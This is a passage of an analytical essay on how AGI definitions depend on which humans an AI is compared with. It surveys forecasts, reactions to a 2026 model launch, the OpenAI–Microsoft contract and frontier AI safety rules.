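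Even if the 90% were accurate, it would be a composite of different experts' scores. The exam's questions fall into eight broad subjects. If these were equally large, an expert who scored 90% in one subject and almost nothing in the others would get about 11% overall. OpenAI's o3-mini got 13.4% on the text-only questions in early 2025, so it was probably already level with such an expert. The models of late 2026 are still well behind the 90% composite.

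### Three decisions

Someone in a remote area who would otherwise see one doctor should compare the AI with that doctor. She doesn't know in advance what illness she has, so the doctor's range matters as much as any one skill. This applies the individual standard within medicine. Nori and colleagues made the same comparison, except that their doctors couldn't look things up, as hers can. She also probably has a common illness, and the system has not been shown to do better than doctors on those. A fair test for her would give generalists their usual aids and a mix of ordinary patients, including some who are healthy.

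A hospital that employs every kind of specialist needs to compare the AI with its own teams. It also needs to know how often the AI succeeds where those teams fail, and how often it leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis. Suppose the teams solve 90 of 100 difficult cases and the AI solves 80. If the AI solves six of the ten cases that the teams missed, using both could raise the total to 96, but only if the doctors could recognize when the AI was right and they were wrong.

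An employer with one post to fill can ignore the AI's breadth, since a company that needs a compliance officer gains nothing from an AI that can also edit films. It needs the AI's score for that occupation, measured against the people who would apply, who may have much less than 14 years of experience. It also needs to count the time spent checking the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If she reviews every attempt and redoes those that lose to a professional's, GPT-5's win rate of 39% saves her only about a tenth of her time. At the 84.9% reported for GPT-5.5, which counts ties as good enough, she would spend about 170 minutes per task, saving more than half her time. These estimates cover only the kinds of task in GDPval, so she would still have to handle the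 meetings and phone calls.

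## How the standard changes the date of AGI's arrival

People who forecast the year AGI will arrive have measured it against very different human standards. The patient, the hospital and the employer can each choose the comparison that suits their decision, but a forecaster has to choose one for everybody.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, describes two levels of AGI in a podcast interview, *The arrival of AGI* (2025). Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow in roughly 2031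 to 2034.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI mostly by lists of tests. Its "weakly general AI" has to pass a short Turing test, solve 90% of a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college admission test), and explore all of an old video game. Its "first general AI system" has to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, write working programs, and average 90% on an exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each. Hardly anyone could average 90% in subjects ranging from law to astronomy, so this fixed score is a composite standard in practice. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast the weaker system for August 2028 and the stronger one for October 2032.

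Another Metaculus question sets one machine against three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces the rules for a market in which people bet play money. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to the machine and the students, choosing questions that favor the students. Everyone can use the internet, but nobody may consult another person. In May 2026, the market's 32 traders put the chance of parity before 2030 at 74%.

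An exam that tests specialists from three fields still compares the AI with individuals, because each student also has to answer the questions outside her own field. If A, B and C from the invented table took such an exam in law, medicine and programming, the best of them would average 56.7 and lose to the AI, which would score 75. If the graders instead took the best of the three answers to every question, the students' composite score would be at least 90, and they would beat the AI.

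*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expects it in 2047.

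In the table, a year without a percentage is the date by which the forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A dash means that the definition, as usually summarized, doesn't mention cost.

| Claim or forecast | People the AI is compared with | Level required | Physical tasks | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Individual people | Broad competence, some of it expert | No | No | Already here in February 2026 |
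| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | What they typically do | No | — | 2028 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | People who take the same tests | Fixed scores on four tests | No | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, parity question | Three graduate students, each on all questions | Parity | No | No | 74% before 2030 (Manifold) |
| Legg, full AGI | Everyone, including the exceptional | New theories, symphonies | No | — | About 2031–2034 |
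| Metaculus, first general AI system | Mostly fixed scores that few individuals could reach | 90% on average in 57 subjects | Yes, a model car | No | 2032 |
| AI researchers, every task | Workers at each task | Better than they are | Yes | Yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals in each occupation | Better than the 90th percentile | Few | — | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, every occupation | Workers in each occupation | Better than they are | Yes | Yes | 2116 |

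### Why the gap can't be put down to the humans alone

Forecasts for the composite standards mostly give later dates. But these standards also tend to require more skill and cover more kinds of work, and some require a low price. The forecasts also come from different people in different years. Any of these differences could explain a twenty-year gap between two rows.

Two dates are easier to compare when they come from the same source. Legg's three to six years is probably the table's most direct estimate of the gap between matching an ordinary person and matching a composite that includes the most exceptional people. It is one man's opinion, though, and his two levels differ both in whose performance counts and in how well the AI must perform. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, but the later one also requires a robot that can build a model car.

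AI researchers' forecasts for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although both use human workers as the comparison and both count physical work and cost. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should hardly be later than the first. The gap seems to come from how the questions were asked. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, and people who have just thought about a whole job may see more obstacles than people who think about tasks in the abstract. The forecasts are also unstable, and the previous year's survey put them at 2060 and 2164.

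The Forecasting Research Institute's year is later than the one for "every task", even though its definition leaves out most physical work. Its required level is high, and it asks when most of the panel will agree, which could be years after the AI exists. The date is also conditional. If there is an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 40%. Without the condition, the median would be later than 2050. (This calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it is approximate.)

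The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides progress toward superintelligence into stages, which Todd lists. An Automated Coder replaces the whole software engineering staff of a leading AI project, and a Superhuman AI Researcher fully automates AI research. Both stages come before the group's "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", the composite of top experts described earlier.

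This order makes sense if AI that automates AI research speeds up everything that follows. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could come soon afterwards. If so, AI could match every kind of specialist soon after matching one, and the choice between the two standards would change the date by less than the table suggests. Someone who doubts that AI research can speed itself up so much should expect a longer gap.

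### A survey that would isolate the comparison class

A survey could measure how the human standard affects forecasts by varying only that standard. The researchers would list, say, 200 tasks that people do at a computer or over the phone, from drafting a will to remembering what a colleague asked for last week. Every respondent would see the same list and the same instructions to ignore cost and forecast when the AI will exist, not when firms will adopt it.

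The survey would randomly assign respondents to four groups, with one sentence worded differently for each group. The first group would read that a single AI must do all 200 tasks at least as well as one particular adult of average overall ability. The second would read that it must do each task at least as well as the median person who regularly does that task. The third and fourth would read the same sentences as the first and second, but with the 90th percentile in place of the average and the median. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of measuring AI against many people instead of one from the effect of requiring more skill.

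Forecasts of this kind vary widely, so the groups have to be large. Suppose the logarithm of the expected wait in years has a standard deviation of 1, so that someone one standard deviation above the middle expects a wait 2.7 times as long. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires a group size of 16 times the variance, divided by the square of the difference. If the composite sentence makes the expected wait 30% longer, the difference is ln 1.3, or about 0.26, and each group needs about 230 people. Four groups would need about 930, a third as many as AI Impacts reached in 2023.

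The survey should also ask some respondents both versions. The composite standard is harder to meet for the same list of skills, so a respondent who gives it an earlier date has probably pictured a different list, such as one with only professional skills.

### How an individual standard can come late

An AI meets a standard on the day it reaches the required level in the last remaining domain on the standard's list. If t(d) is the date it reaches that level in domain d, AGI arrives on the latest t(d), and the other domains don't affect the date.

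Suppose an AI reaches the level of a typical professional in programming in 2025, in law in 2027 and in medicine in 2028. It reaches the level of D, the generalist from the invented table, a year or two earlier in each. It can't remember last week's work as well as people do until 2036. If the standards cover only the three professions, the AI meets the individual standard in about 2026 and the composite standard in 2028. If they also cover memory, it meets both in 2036, because D remembers last week's work as well as any specialist does.

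The choice between one person and many experts changes the date only if professional expertise is the last ability AI acquires. If the last ability is one that every adult has, AI meets both standards at the same time. AI can meet a standard based on one person that includes such an ability years after it meets a standard based on many experts that leaves it out.

Uncertainty pushes the forecast date back further. Suppose five ordinary abilities are still missing, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they depend on five unrelated advances, the chance of having all of them by then is about 3%. If one advance would supply them all, the chance is 50%. People who expect continual learning to fix several weaknesses at once can therefore reasonably forecast much earlier dates than people who expect each weakness to need its own advance.

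It isn't clear which abilities AI will gain last. In spring 2026, Todd found AI worse than almost all people at several abilities, and worse than human experts at novel research and at leading a company. AI has since improved in at least one ordinary area of weakness, operating a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test of this skill and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

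### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Business Standard reports that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

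Brockman gave no definition at the launch, but he had used one in an April interview, which Versolexis transcribes. He predicted AGI within a couple of years that would still be jagged, but whose "floor" would cover almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is close to the individual standard, since it rules out missing abilities, although it doesn't specify how well the AI must do each task. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he predicted instead that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A model could do that while many people with higher thresholds still had good reason not to call it AGI.

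Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. He offered no definition either, as AGI Society points out. Earlier in the year, however, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. According to R&D World, his standard then was that an AI agent could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. Huang added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. In other words, he thought AI could do what one lucky entrepreneur might do, but that many copies of it could not match a company. He might well say the same of Astra. But one successful app is an achievement in one domain, so it shows little about generality, no matter who would otherwise have made it.

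Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had attempted "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus thinks Astra does not meet the conventional definitions of AGI because nobody has shown that it has the full range of necessary abilities.

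Marcus also refers to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up. According to AGI Society, an AI that does at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality. Many educated people could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or novel. But three of them are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and an AI that does the other seven still needs one of these to reach eight. Almost everybody alive would fail, so the exclusion argument applies fully to this test. Marcus also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult.

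Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics like Marcus of raising the standard for AGI toward superintelligence. It argues that AGI is here but "barely competent", by a definition it published in August 2025. At the first of the definition's four stages, an AI works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over days, and notices gaps in its own knowledge. Forrester was right to fix its criteria in advance, but this stage includes no comparison with people, and an AI that works in one domain under supervision is hard to distinguish from a good narrow AI.

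Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, applies two standards to Astra in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He first says he would be amazed if Astra matched "all human cognitive capabilities", which is a composite standard. He then offers to eat his hat if there aren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a much stronger objection, because every adult can do such things too, so an AI that can't do them also fails the individual standard. However, Walsh doesn't name any of these things, so his objection is a prediction.

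Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, denies that anyone can decide whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She also objects to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Astra nearly completed the ARC Prize Foundation's test using OpenAI's preferred software, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

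In November, Altman did specify which humans he was comparing AI with. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* reports that he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had not, in most cases, been as smart as the best scientists at the start of the year, and that it now was. This standard combines the best scientists, but it covers only science and is weakened by "in most cases". He presented no specific evidence. An AI could meet this standard and still fail a test of ordinary adult abilities.

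### Newer models and newer claims

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, probably gives the most careful verdict on a newer model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This standard is a composite of typical experts, and it leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and therefore most whole jobs. He concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he also calls jagged AGI.

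Mollick's evidence shows how the human standard can change from task to task without anyone noticing. He compares a short film that the model made with code to a human expert's. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced its business plan, and he rates its research paper above what he expects of second-year PhD students. These students aren't yet experts, so the business plan and the paper are weaker evidence for his definition than the film is. Most of the failures he describes are failures of judgment. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Its first version of a poetry course was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't detect the problem.

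Elon Musk went further than Altman. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on November 22 he declared that superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Musk named no model. Even if the proof is correct, it would show AI surpassing every mathematician on only one problem, which would satisfy neither the individual nor the composite standard.

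NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun's reply that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Another user answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is a fair point about any comparison of learning speed.

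LeCun's examples are physical, so they count against AGI having arrived only if the definition includes physical tasks. Most of the definitions in the table don't. Someone who leaves out physical tasks can accept everything LeCun writes about cars and robots and still believe that AI has reached AGI.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the date of AGI could have had large financial consequences. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft could lose some of these rights if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

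AGI therefore needed a definition. The charter already contained one, but The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test. This is the $100 billion test mentioned earlier. Keep the Future Human describes the amount as revenue, while the original press reports described it as profits. The difference is large, since a company can have high revenue and still lose money. Neither version compares the AI with any human.

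The companies changed the terms in October 2025. Microsoft secured its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. How long OpenAI paid could therefore have depended on which humans the panel used as the standard. A panel that followed Chen and colleagues might have approved a declaration within months, while one that required AGI to match the best specialist in every field might have waited for years.

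The companies removed the clause in April 2026, before any panel had to decide, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue only until 2030, up to a fixed limit. According to Exame, OpenAI is no longer formally obliged to announce that it has reached AGI. When Brockman announced his personal belief less than five months later, it had no effect on the contract.

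### Laws and safety rules

Most rules that now bind AI developers don't depend on whether a system is AGI. Some set a threshold based on human experts, but one field at a time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model causes mass casualties by giving "expert-level assistance" in making a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

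The comparison here is with a specialist in weapons or a related science, so it doesn't matter whether the model can also practice law or remember events from last week. The phrase also doesn't specify how skilled that specialist is, and a model that matches a typical graduate chemist is probably much less dangerous than one that matches the best weapons designer.

OpenAI's safety rules use a threshold that doesn't compare models with humans. Fried describes the "critical" level for cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level, and the company has limited its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This restriction would be just as sensible if everybody agreed that Astra isn't AGI.

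The label may still affect how seriously people take AI, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Todd worries that calling current systems AGI leads people to ask why the world hasn't changed more, and so to ignore warnings about systems that could do almost everything a person can. Forrester wants managers to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard because it expects the phrase to change their plans. Both could be right about different audiences. A manager who hears that AGI has arrived may reasonably start planning for AI agents that work under supervision, while a legislator who hears the same news but sees little change in the economy since last year may conclude that AGI requires little preparation.
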